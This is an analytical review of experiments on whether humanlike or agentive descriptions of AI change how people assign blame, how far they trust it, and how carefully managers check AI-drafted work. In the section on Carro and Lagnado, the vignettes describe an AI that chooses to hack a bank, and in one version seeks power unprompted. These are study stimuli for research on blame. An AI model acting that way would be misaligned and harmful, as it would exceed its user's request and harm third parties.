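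In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tried to directly increase how much of a mind people saw in an AI. In one story, an AI decides the order in which a university's medical staff get COVID-19 vaccines and favours people with high status. Some participants read that the AI was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys reading and hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Others read about a nameless program. Among the 163 participants, those who read the personal description attributed more thinking and feeling to the AI and rated its fault at 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.36 in the other group.

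The two versions differed in grammar as well as in personal details. In the humanlike version "Tay determined the order", while in the plain version the program "was used to determine the order". Some of the extra blame could therefore come from describing the program as an agent rather than an instrument. In a later experiment about an AI that shows violent videos to children, the AI was called Tony and liked playing the guitar, but he was also described as having "situational awareness" and being able to make intentional decisions. Readers who blamed Tony may have been responding to those stated abilities rather than to his hobby.

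Joo's first study measured mind perception without trying to change it. The 180 participants read stories based on real incidents and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They assigned the AI about 8% of it on average. People who saw more of a mind in the AI held it more responsible, and how much they thought it could feel predicted this better than how much they thought it could think.

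Other evidence points to a much weaker link. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. The share of fault they gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much thinking and feeling they saw in AI systems (about 0.1 for each), and either correlation could be due to chance. But Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems that participants use in daily life, whereas Joo asked about Tony, the AI in the story. People who think their own chatbot has no mind may well still see one in Tony.

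### Who decided to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado tested perceived autonomy more directly with their bank-hacking stories. Fifty people read the basic story, in which the user, Henry Brown, asks only for money. They rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI as the greater cause, at 80 compared with 42 for Brown.

If Brown orders the hacking, it is a case of misuse, where a person deliberately uses the AI for harm. If the AI chooses to hack, as in the basic story, it is a case of misalignment, where the system pursues something its user did not want. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gives the instructions and a human does the hacking. The table shows average blame in each version.

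| Who does what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI sets the goal and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

In the top three rows, the AI does the hacking itself, so its physical contribution is about the same in each. But its blame rises by 26 points when it also chooses the method. Its causal rating rises too, from 62 to 80, so people seem to consider choice even when they judge causes.

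In the third version, the AI has even more autonomy. It starts seeking power after Brown tells it about his political plans, and it decides to get money without any request from him. Participants blamed it no more than the AI that had only chosen how to carry out a request. Brown still received a rating of 49, although he had only told a chatbot about his plans. Some participants may have chosen a number near the middle because they were unsure, and others may always want to hold a person responsible.

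Following orders excuses an AI more than it excuses a human. Participants gave 47 points of blame to an AI that obeyed a human and 87 points to a human who obeyed an AI. Perceived autonomy could explain the difference, since a person can refuse an instruction and people may think a machine can't. Mind perception could also explain it, since the human has more of a mind than the AI in every version.

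*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference between humans and machines. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and neither took orders from the other. Participants blamed whichever of them broke a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally. Meier and colleagues conclude that people apply the same moral standards to humans and to machines they see as autonomous. Research on cars is less consistent. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

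Two other findings support the link between autonomy and blame. In an experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, participants gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously than to one that did not, even when that behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. The link seems to apply to people as well. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that observers blame a person more for an AI's mistake if the person could have taken control, even if only in theory.

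Perceived autonomy therefore explains more of these results than the other two links. Feeling has the least support, because its main evidence is a correlation in Joo's first study. But the large effects of autonomy come from stories that change who made the decision. When Dawtry and Callan changed only the label, the effect was about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

### Who gets off more lightly

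If people blame the AI, they may blame someone else less. Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a system makes its own decisions and nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) discusses the argument that the owner, the user and the programmer might all escape blame in such a case. Experiments can't settle who *should* be held responsible for the harm, but they can show whether people blame the humans less when they blame the AI.

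When participants rate each party separately, those in charge of safety usually don't escape blame. Dawtry and Callan asked about a manager who was directly responsible for employees' health and safety. Participants blamed the manager equally whether the story used the word "robot" or "machine". In another of their studies, 282 people read about a military robot that opened fire during a raid in which a civilian girl was fatally wounded. They blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one (3.53 against 2.95 out of 7), but rated the commanding officer's blame at about 5.0 in both versions. In Joo's study, the company and the programmer each received slightly more blame when the AI was Tay, although those differences could be due to chance.

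Users do sometimes escape some of the blame. The driver in Longin's study received less blame when the AI assistant was active, and Brown's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the crime. But Brown also did less wrong in that version, since he only asked for money. According to *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), blame moves towards other parties as a driver or soldier becomes less involved in the harm. People may be right to shift blame in this way.

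Two of Carro and Lagnado's results are harder to justify. In one study, they added a developer who had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants gave the developer about 82 points of blame and hardly changed their ratings of the AI, but they blamed the user less. In another study, they described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown made the same request for money as before, but his blame fell from 50 to 28. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the components, leaving less for the human. The groups they compared came from separate studies, so differences between the samples may explain some of the drop.

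If the result holds up, describing a system's inner workings may reduce blame on its user more than giving the system a human name does. A company could describe almost any AI product as several components, but nobody seems to have tested whether doing so would also reduce blame on the company.

### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Participants in these studies could blame every party as much as they liked, but much of the evidence that companies escape blame comes from studies that limited how much participants could blame each party.

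Return to the pharmacy, and suppose that readers rate its responsibility at 80 out of 100 and the chatbot's at 20. A reporter rewrites the story so that the chatbot seems more like an agent. Readers now rate the chatbot at 60 and still rate the pharmacy at 80. The pharmacy's share of the total is:

before: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

after: 80 / (80 + 60) = 57%

The pharmacy's share of the blame has fallen by 23 percentage points, although no one's opinion of it has improved. A researcher who asked only about shares might report that describing the system as an agent protects pharmacies from blame.

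Joo used both methods and got different results. In the experiment with Tony, 101 participants divided 100% of the blame among five parties. The AI's average share was 10.2% in the humanlike version and 5.8% in the plain one, while the company's was 23.2% and 29.5% respectively. In the experiment with Tay, where participants rated each party separately, the company's average blame rating was 6.04 in the humanlike version and 5.63 in the plain one.

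Because the shares have a fixed total, Tony's gain had to lower other parties' shares, but this doesn't fully explain the drop in the company's share. If Tony's extra 4.4 points had come from the four human parties in proportion to their existing shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points. It lost 6.3, and the programmer's share rose. So participants may really have moved responsibility from the company to the AI, perhaps because, as Joo suggests, a company's role is vaguer than a programmer's.

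Chance could also explain it. Joo's p-value of 0.045 for the company comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval for the company's change runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of 1. The two experiments also used different stories and listed different parties. Isolating the effect of the question format would require giving everyone the same story and randomly assigning half to divide the blame among the parties and half to rate each party.

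People sometimes treat responsibility as a fixed amount without being told to. *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship* cites research in which people's ratings of two actors tended to add up to 100%. Ratings of three or more actors didn't, unless the researchers told participants to divide a set number of points. Stories with one human and one machine may therefore encourage trade-offs that would shrink if they also mentioned a manufacturer and a regulator. In the last of their three studies, Meier and colleagues found that more blame for one party went with less for the other, whichever of the two was the machine.

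Carro and Lagnado's averages fall in between. In the five versions in the table, the two blame ratings add up to between 120 and 144. When the AI became two components, the three ratings added up to about 177. Participants weren't dividing 100 points, but they blamed Brown somewhat less when they had another party to rate.

Whether others should escape blame depends on the case. If two poisoners each give someone a fatal dose, neither is less guilty because of the other, but if each gives half a fatal dose, it makes more sense to say each contributed less to the death. The pharmacy's case has elements of both. Putting an untested chatbot online is equally careless however independent the chatbot seems, but a reader could fairly hold the pharmacy less responsible for an answer that no reasonable test would have revealed.

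### Which measure suits which decision

Some real decisions do divide a fixed amount. When a court splits the cost of an injury between two companies, or business partners split a bonus, a smaller share for one means a larger share for the other. Asking participants to assign shares suits these cases, but the parties listed must match those who can pay. An experiment that lets participants assign 40% to the chatbot doesn't show what a court would do with that 40%.

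Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly by asking mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants in this analysis, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

Three participants started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, and ended with very different ones:

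| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third cut the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the 97 cases where jurors had assigned fault to the AI, some of that fault shifted to the victim or the user when jurors divided it again without the AI. Much of this shift was rescaling, as in the third row of the table. But in 27% of the cases that could be rescaled, the victim or the user ended up with more fault than rescaling would give them. Where courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of fault, a rise in that share from 10% to 25% would cost a victim with a $100,000 loss $15,000. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency in jurors' answers, because Nguyen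 and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

The jurors in the last two rows show how blaming an AI could help a company even though the AI can't pay. The company did not take on all of the AI's share of the fault, and the people it might have compensated ended up with more of it. Critics of agentive framing usually have a simpler process in mind, in which the company escapes because people blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, so we don't know whether agentive framing would make this kind of shift in fault more common.

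Other decisions concern one party at a time. A prosecutor deciding whether to charge an executive, or a board deciding whether to dismiss one, has to consider what the executive did. A customer deciding whether to go back to the pharmacy has no reason to divide blame among several parties. Separate ratings suit these decisions better, and in the invented example the pharmacy's rating stays at 80. A ranking, like the one Hou and colleagues used, is closer to the choice facing a regulator who has the staff to investigate only one company. It can show who is blamed most, but a company could lose half its blame and keep the same place.

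## Whether humanlike descriptions change trust and beliefs about AI

Critics of humanlike language about AI worry at least as much about trust as about blame. Francis Hunger, whom Inie and colleagues quote, argues that such language feeds hype and "covers up the negative consequences of AI use". In 2022 Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced plans to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning", because the public might overestimate what the technology can do. Others object to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", since the word may suggest that the chatbot perceives things.

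These critics argue that someone who reads that a diagnostic app "understands" symptoms can credit it with abilities it lacks, trust it too much and follow advice that needed checking. Inie and colleagues add that people who see a system handle data well may assume it can also handle complex decisions or ethical questions. Many companies hope humanlike descriptions will increase trust, and much of the research on humanlike technology is about how to increase it. But Hou and colleagues point out that the argument often depends on readers seeing an AI differently when a text describes it in humanlike terms, and that few people have tested whether they do.

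The experiments below test the early steps of this argument by measuring what people believe about an AI and whether they say they trust it. In nearly all of them, participants read about an AI without using one. The experiments cover text written about a system, not what a chatbot says about itself.

### Choosing between two products

Inie and colleagues ran what seems to be the first direct test, with 954 participants. They wrote short pitches for eight pairs of products, such as two legal programs or two drone systems, and randomly assigned the humanlike pitch to one product in each pair. The 333 people in the first study chose both the product they would trust more for their own use and the one they thought would give its users better output. The 621 people in the second study made only one of these choices. Between the studies, the researchers changed which of their four classes of humanlike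 wording each pair received.

Participants chose the humanlike pitch 51.0% of the time when thinking of their own use and 50.9% when thinking of other users. With nearly 5,000 choices per question, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. If humanlike wording attracts people to products in general, the average effect is tiny.

However, wording can only change the choice of someone who finds the two products about equally appealing. The published counts show how often people chose one product of a pair for their own use when its pitch was humanlike and when it was plain:

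| Product (and its rival) | First study, humanlike | First study, plain | Second study, humanlike | Second study, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| re-Commender (IntelliTrade), recommendations | 74% | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| MonAI Maker (Cameron), personal assistants | 61% | 50% | 71% | 60% |
| AquaSentinel (AI Scan Guards), drones | 39% | 52% | 48% | 49% |
| Judy (JurisDecide), legal software | 43% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
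| WardrobEase (Shoppr), shopping | 19% | 19% | 22% | 19% |

About four in five people preferred Shoppr to WardrobEase whatever the pitches said, so we learn little from that pair about the effect of wording. The humanlike pitch helped recommendation apps and personal assistants in both studies, even though the studies used different classes of wording. For drones, people preferred the plain pitch in the first study but not in the second. Inie and colleagues ran 32 tests of this kind and found five significant results, when chance alone would produce one or two. They conclude that the type of product, combined with the wording, matters more than the wording alone. That seems right, but only two or three products stood out, so we can't tell which others would show the same effects.

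The paper reports that people preferred the plain pitch for Judy but the humanlike pitch for JurisDecide. This difference is probably a mistake. In the first study, the humanlike pitch for JurisDecide got more votes because more people saw it (177, compared with 138 for the plain pitch). Of those who saw the humanlike pitch, 50% chose it, compared with 57% of those who saw the plain one.

Age was the only personal characteristic that predicted a preference, and this may also be chance. The 26 participants aged 61 to 65 strongly preferred humanlike descriptions, while the 37 aged 66 or over preferred plain ones. There is no obvious reason for preferences to reverse at 66, and Inie and colleagues decline to generalize from such small groups. Gender, education, socio-economic status and knowledge of computers made no significant difference.

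Participants could also explain their choices. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. Some assumed that a human was supervising the system, although the pitch didn't mention one. Others didn't realize that the plain pitches described AI. One participant trusted a product more because "this one doesn't use neural networks". The product did use them, but the plain pitch called them "weighted networks". Another participant, after reading that Cameron was "powered by automatic pattern matching", said they would trust it with their data more than any AI.

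These readers drew a false conclusion from the wording that critics consider more accurate. They also show that the plain pitches sometimes changed both how human the product sounded and whether people recognized it as AI. If some readers trust AI less than other software, hiding the AI could make a plain pitch more attractive and cancel out an advantage of humanlike wording. An earlier experiment by Langer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge a decision-making system differently when researchers call it an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "AI". Inie and colleagues found that the effect of wording depended on the product, and they consider this support for what Langer and colleagues found.

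### Eight pages about AI

Hou and colleagues asked about beliefs rather than trust. Their 815 participants lived in the United States and had no background in computer science, though 89% had used a chatbot. In the main experiment, 718 of them read three published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, edited to describe the systems in humanlike or plain terms. The articles on language models were an explainer, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. The feature described what nobody fully understands about the models as "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the humanlike version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

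Before and after reading, participants answered questions in five groups:

- who is responsible when an AI contributes to harm
- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts
- how much safety testing can achieve
- whether AI is good or bad for society

These gave 13 outcomes. When Hou and colleagues combined the data for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of wording on 12 of them. For those 12, the data were between about four and nine times as probable if wording made no difference as if it did. The result was inconclusive for the question of whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do.

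A fifth group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The table shows average changes for some of the outcomes. The first three rows use five-point scales, and the last uses ranks from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least responsible).

| | Language models, humanlike | Language models, plain | Recommendation systems, humanlike | Recommendation systems, plain | Doomsday |
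|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans could lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| Rank of the AI's responsibility | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.07 |

Readers of the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, and the evidence for both changes is strong. So reading a few articles can change people's minds about AI, even though humanlike wording didn't change them here.

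In the row on losing control, the before and after scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers asked different questions each time. The earlier questions included whether AI can influence people's opinions, and the later ones included whether humans might become unable to turn it off. Fewer people agreed with the later statements, so the average fell in every group. It fell least in the Doomsday group, which suggests that the alarming articles made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been. However, Hou and colleagues tested only the change within that group, and the result was inconclusive. The average also fell about twice as far among readers of articles on recommendation systems as among readers of articles on language models, so the articles' topic seems to have mattered more than how they described it.

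The evidence against small effects is weaker than the main analysis suggests. When Hou and colleagues analysed each technology separately, 17 of the 26 Bayes factors favoured no effect. Only five did when they assumed that any real effect would be about half as large, and most of the rest became inconclusive. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against effects of the size they expected but little evidence about effects half that size, although they describe their results as generally consistent across these assumptions. They acknowledge that a small effect could matter if millions of people read humanlike descriptions every day, and that effects might build up with exposure beyond a single session.

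Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopt humanlike language. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the humanlike phrases in their descriptions. For the language-model packets, they found strong evidence that the wording made no difference. They also report strong evidence that the Doomsday packet increased such phrases, but the Bayes factor is 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

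The results on responsibility are the least informative. Rankings can stay the same even when the amount of blame changes a lot. The Doomsday packet didn't clearly change the rankings either, so we don't know whether any text of this length could. It was also unclear who counted as the "user" in the restaurant scenarios, since both the restaurant and its customer used the chatbot.

The edited articles in Hou and colleagues' study explained how AI works but didn't describe any harms. Those came afterwards, in scenarios that were the same for everyone and began with a person or business using an AI. For example, "A math teacher uses AI to generate course material" presents the AI as a tool. The study therefore tested whether humanlike wording about one system affects judgements about another that is presented as a tool. Someone who has just read that Netflix's software "makes predictions" has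 little reason to think differently about a maths teacher's worksheets. This result doesn't contradict Petersen and Almor, who varied the wording of the failure itself.

### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Governments and manufacturers often speak of "trustworthy AI", while philosophers who think people can rely on machines but not trust them prefer "reliable". *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested whether the choice of word matters. Its 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then judged three scenarios about AI that assists drivers. The researchers had predicted that "trustworthy" would make participants blame the AI less.

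Participants assigned nearly the same average blame whether the AI was called "trustworthy" (3.50 on a five-point scale) or "reliable" (3.52), and the confidence interval excludes differences larger than about 0.14 points. The label also did not significantly change how accountable they held the AI, or how confident they would feel driving with it or learning to do so.

Participants then answered eight questions about accepting the technology. Those who had read about "trustworthy AI" were no more likely to think that it would act in their best interest, to find it competent or to intend to use it. They agreed more that it would be easy to learn (p = 0.048) and that it "cares about our well-being" (p = 0.003), but only the second result would remain significant after a standard correction for eight tests. Dorsch and Deroy note that the guidelines for "trustworthy AI" said such a system should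 care about ethical norms, so participants may simply have remembered what they had read.

Both words are compliments, and every group read a description of AI that used at least one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether calling a system trustworthy works better than not praising it.

In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) gave 280 Italians one of three texts: a history of AI, a technical account of what AI can do, or, as a neutral comparison, a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then rated their trust in six imagined AI systems that recommended or generated something in healthcare, insurance or personal relationships. Trust did not differ significantly between those who had read about AI and those who had read the recipe (p = 0.20).

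The researchers call the one-page history "human-centred", but it covered milestones and innovations and did not describe AI in humanlike words. This preregistered experiment is therefore better evidence about introductions to AI in general than about anthropomorphic language. Guidi and colleagues also warn that their sample may have been too small to detect whether a text works better for one kind of system than another. People trusted AI most in insurance, slightly less in healthcare and much less in relationships. People who already liked AI also trusted the systems more.

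### Calling the AI a teammate

Asana and Microsoft present AI agents as "teammates," according to Hoffa's *Teammate or tool?*, an article from Purdue University. The psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson tells Hoffa that organizations probably hope the label will improve cooperation, but that research has not yet shown that it does. Employees may instead resist the label or feel that the company values them less.

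Harris-Watson and two colleagues tested the effect of the label in *What's in a Name?* (2026), beginning with a survey of 751 employees who used AI at work at least weekly. Those who saw their AI as a teammate credited it with more ability to think and feel, and those who credited it with more of this ability also tended to trust it more. A survey can't establish which came first, since people who get on well with a chatbot may start to think of it as a teammate, whatever their employer calls it.

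The next two studies assigned the label at random. Students imagined that an AI was joining their team at work. In one study, 485 students read that the newcomer was either a "teammate" or a "support", and for half of them the newcomer was a human instead of an AI. Students rated the "teammate" AI slightly higher than the "support" AI on ability to think (4.68 compared with 4.35 out of 7), but the difference fell just short of significance. The label didn't change how students saw a human newcomer, perhaps because people already know that humans have minds.

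The other study, with 505 students, used a stronger contrast, between "teammate" and "tool". Here, calling the AI a teammate did raise its ratings for both thinking and feeling. In both studies the researchers dropped nearly half of the original students for failing checks on attention and on what they had read, so the results describe careful readers, whereas an employee who skims an announcement may not notice the label.

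Students who saw more of a mind in the AI also tended to find it more useful and easier to work with, and to be more willing to work with it. When Harris-Watson and colleagues adjusted for how much of a mind students saw, the "teammate" label was linked to lower scores on all three measures, by between 0.27 and 0.42 points. They suggest that the label raises these scores by making the AI seem more capable of thought, but may also lower them by making people feel that their jobs are at risk.

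The statistics could produce this pattern even if the label did no harm. Suppose two students both rate the AI's mind at 4 out of 7, one after reading "teammate" and the other after reading "tool". If the "teammate" label raised the first student's rating, the second student was probably more enthusiastic about AI to begin with, and an enthusiast will also find the AI more useful. Comparing students with equal ratings would then make "teammate" look worse than "tool", although the label hadn't changed anyone's opinion of how useful the AI was.

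A manager deciding what to call an AI needs to know the overall effect, before any adjustment for mind perception. For two of the three outcomes, the "teammate" label had no significant overall link with acceptance. Harris-Watson and colleagues also report that the negative links did not appear consistently across their studies. There is therefore little evidence that calling an AI a "teammate" either reduces acceptance or increases it.

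In *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026), the label failed at an earlier stage, because it didn't detectably change how people saw the AI. About 150 participants in Germany imagined a working day with an AI that the text presented as either a tool or a teammate. The teammate text described working together and communicating, rather than only giving the AI a job title. Participants then rated the AI from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). Both groups saw it as a tool, with an average rating of 28 after the tool text and 31 after the teammate text, a difference that chance could easily explain.

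The researchers then ignored the two texts and compared people by how they saw the AI. Those who saw it more as a teammate felt more cohesion with it, meaning a sense of belonging together as a team (a correlation of 0.80), and trusted it more (0.60). The cohesion result is less impressive than it looks because the two sets of questions overlap. The questions about seeing the AI as a teammate included one on whether "the AI and I together form a social unit", and those about cohesion included one on having a good relationship with the AI. People who agree with one will nearly always agree with the other. The trust result is also a correlation, so it can't show that a company would gain trust by changing the label, especially since the label did not change how people saw the AI.

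### Beliefs about minds and motives

Some descriptions change what people believe about AI. *Portraying large language models as machines tools or companions* reports an experiment in which participants watched short videos that portrayed the models in one of these three ways. Those who saw the companion videos credited the models with more mental capacities. Overall, participants were most willing to credit the models with abilities related to thinking, less willing to credit them with emotions, and least willing to credit them with bodily sensations.

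Together with the comparison of "teammate" and "tool", this supports the critics' claim that people can come to see more of a mind in an AI because of how others present it. It doesn't necessarily follow that they will trust it more, as the critics also argue. Among the factory workers in the study by Kopp and colleagues, the humanlike description raised trust only in those who saw the robot as a partner. Someone who fears for their job may find a machine more threatening if it seems to have a mind.

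Studies of metaphors and of beliefs about an AI's motives suggest larger effects than the studies of edited articles do. Inie and colleagues cite *Conceptual metaphors impact perceptions of human-AI collaboration* (Khadpe and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that even a short description can influence how people judge a digital system. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that people's ideas about a chatbot's motives affected their trust in it. According to Guidi and colleagues, an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) showed that giving users different beliefs about an AI's motives changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it.

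This doesn't necessarily conflict with the null results. People who are told that a chatbot has good motives have a reason to trust it, whether or not the claim is true. Reading that software "makes predictions", rather than that a company uses it to make predictions, tells them almost nothing new about what the software does or how well it does it. The Doomsday packet also worked by making claims about AI, while the edited packets changed only the wording. Guidi and colleagues expected their texts to change trust partly because of the experiment on motives. But a history of AI gives readers no reason to think that a particular insurance app has good motives, which may be why reading one raised their trust no more than reading a recipe for tiramisu did.

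## How role labels affect the checking of AI work

When a company has someone approve an AI's work before using it, a mistake does harm only if the reviewer misses it. What the company calls the AI could affect how closely the reviewer looks. The label "teammate", for example, seems to do little to change how willing people are to work with an AI, but it could still affect how carefully they check its work.

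In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Emma Wiles, the Boston University researcher who led the managers' experiment, explains the idea by comparing AI with a spreadsheet. People who find an error in their spreadsheet think they made a mistake, she says, but if they had been calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve made it. *Adding AI to the Org Chart* (Krass) describes a company that named its AI agent Kevin. A manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

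Wiles and colleagues predict that managers will check an AI's drafts less carefully if they think of it as an employee rather than a tool. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool is the budget's author and expects to answer for it, and earlier research suggests that people check more carefully when they expect others to judge their decisions. When an employee drafts the budget, the manager is supervising someone else's work, so any errors seem to be the employee's responsibility. The manager can still reject the draft, but may leave the real decisions to the employee, who knows the details.

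The opposite is also plausible. Managers answer for what their staff do, and a manager with a new subordinate may read everything twice.

### Less effort on a shared task

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. In a tug-of-war, each person may pull a little less hard because the others are pulling too and nobody can tell who has eased off.

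Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for social loafing in people working with a robot. Participants searched circuit boards for manufacturing defects, either alone or after a robot had inspected and marked the boards. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. Participants who worked with it found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

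Both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high, although Tech.co's *Study*, a news report, describes people as exerting less effort when they think a robot will make up for it. If the people working with the robot were loafing, they did it by looking without paying full attention, which a supervisor watching them would not have noticed. But they may have missed more defects because they had fewer unmarked ones to find, and people often overlook things that turn up rarely. They may also have missed more because the robot had earned some trust, rather than because they saw the task as shared.

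*Idle Minds* reports a series of experiments in which the effect of AI on social loafing varied. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks had 28 people brainstorm in groups of four with help from a chatbot. Some left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to show much, but the researchers observed that the chatbot's effect on people's sense of responsibility depended on how they saw the chatbot. A label that changes how people see an AI might therefore also change how hard they work.

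### Five documents and three authors

The largest test of this so far is an experiment by Wiles and colleagues. Three of the four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organization lists AI agents on an organizational chart or something similar.

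The researchers explain what such an agent does by describing an invented one called Heath Ledger, which works in accounts payable. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and sends them to the right person, but it can't release a payment until a manager signs off.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Human resources managers reviewed draft job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed draft budgets. The researchers randomly assigned 261 managers to read that an AI tool had produced the drafts, 274 to read that the AI employee ALEX-3 had written them, and 278 to read that a human employee called Alex had. The drafts and the planted errors were the same whoever the supposed author was.

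The researchers scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of errors caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 30 errors. One manager flags 15 passages, 10 of which contain errors, giving a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 score of 0.44. Another manager flags 13 passages, 8 of which contain errors, giving a precision of 0.62, a recall of 0.27 and an F1 score of 0.37. The second manager caught 20% fewer errors, but the F1 score is only 16% lower because each manager raised five false alarms.

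F1 measures how well someone checked, which isn't quite the same as how hard they tried. A manager who concentrated for the full 20 minutes could still score low if they were bad at spotting errors. But managers were assigned to groups at random, so a difference in F1 between the groups would suggest that the label changed how people worked.

### No average effect, and a large one in some companies

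Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee made almost no difference. Wiles and colleagues found larger differences among managers who had said in the earlier survey that their companies already list AI agents on a chart. The table compares ALEX-3 with the AI tool, using figures from the paper's preliminary March 2026 draft.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with ALEX-3 | Companies with AI on a chart: AI tool | Companies with AI on a chart: change with ALEX-3 |
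|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Recall | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review at a possible cost | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability managers gave themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability managers gave the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the average change in F1 runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, so the label is unlikely to have lowered the average score by more than about 8%. This experiment gives little reason to expect worse checking at a company that starts calling its software an employee and has done nothing similar before.

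Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters only where people find it credible. In a company that has never treated an AI as staff, "AI employee" may sound like marketing. If the AI appears on the organization chart and has assigned duties, managers may take the phrase literally and treat its drafts as somebody else's work.

The managers in these companies were also more likely to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66%, versus 59% elsewhere). But they scored slightly lower than other managers when the drafts came from a tool.

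Later versions of the paper give similar results. According to Dunham, the July 2026 version, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, also reports that error detection fell by about 16% in these companies. In November 2026, Ragnar Heil, who writes about AI agents, summarized a version with a different subtitle. In that version, Wiles and colleagues report that these managers detected 17% fewer errors, with the same changes in requests for review and accountability as in March. But all these versions report the same experiment, so their agreement doesn't make the finding more certain.

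### How few managers the result rests on

The March draft doesn't say how many managers in each group work at companies that list AI agents. If they made up 23% of the experiment, as they did of the survey, there were about 187 of them, or roughly 62 for each supposed author. Wiles and colleagues could calculate F1 for only 713 managers, which would leave about 55 per group for the main result.

The estimate of −0.07 also depends on an assumption. In simplified form, the researchers' model is:

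F1 = a + b × ALEX-3 + c × human + d × chart + e × (ALEX-3 × chart)

Here "chart" is 1 if the manager's company has a chart that lists AI agents and 0 otherwise. The effect of the ALEX-3 label is b in companies without such a chart and b + e in companies with one. The researchers estimated b at 0.015 and e at −0.084, so the estimated effect in companies with such a chart is −0.069.

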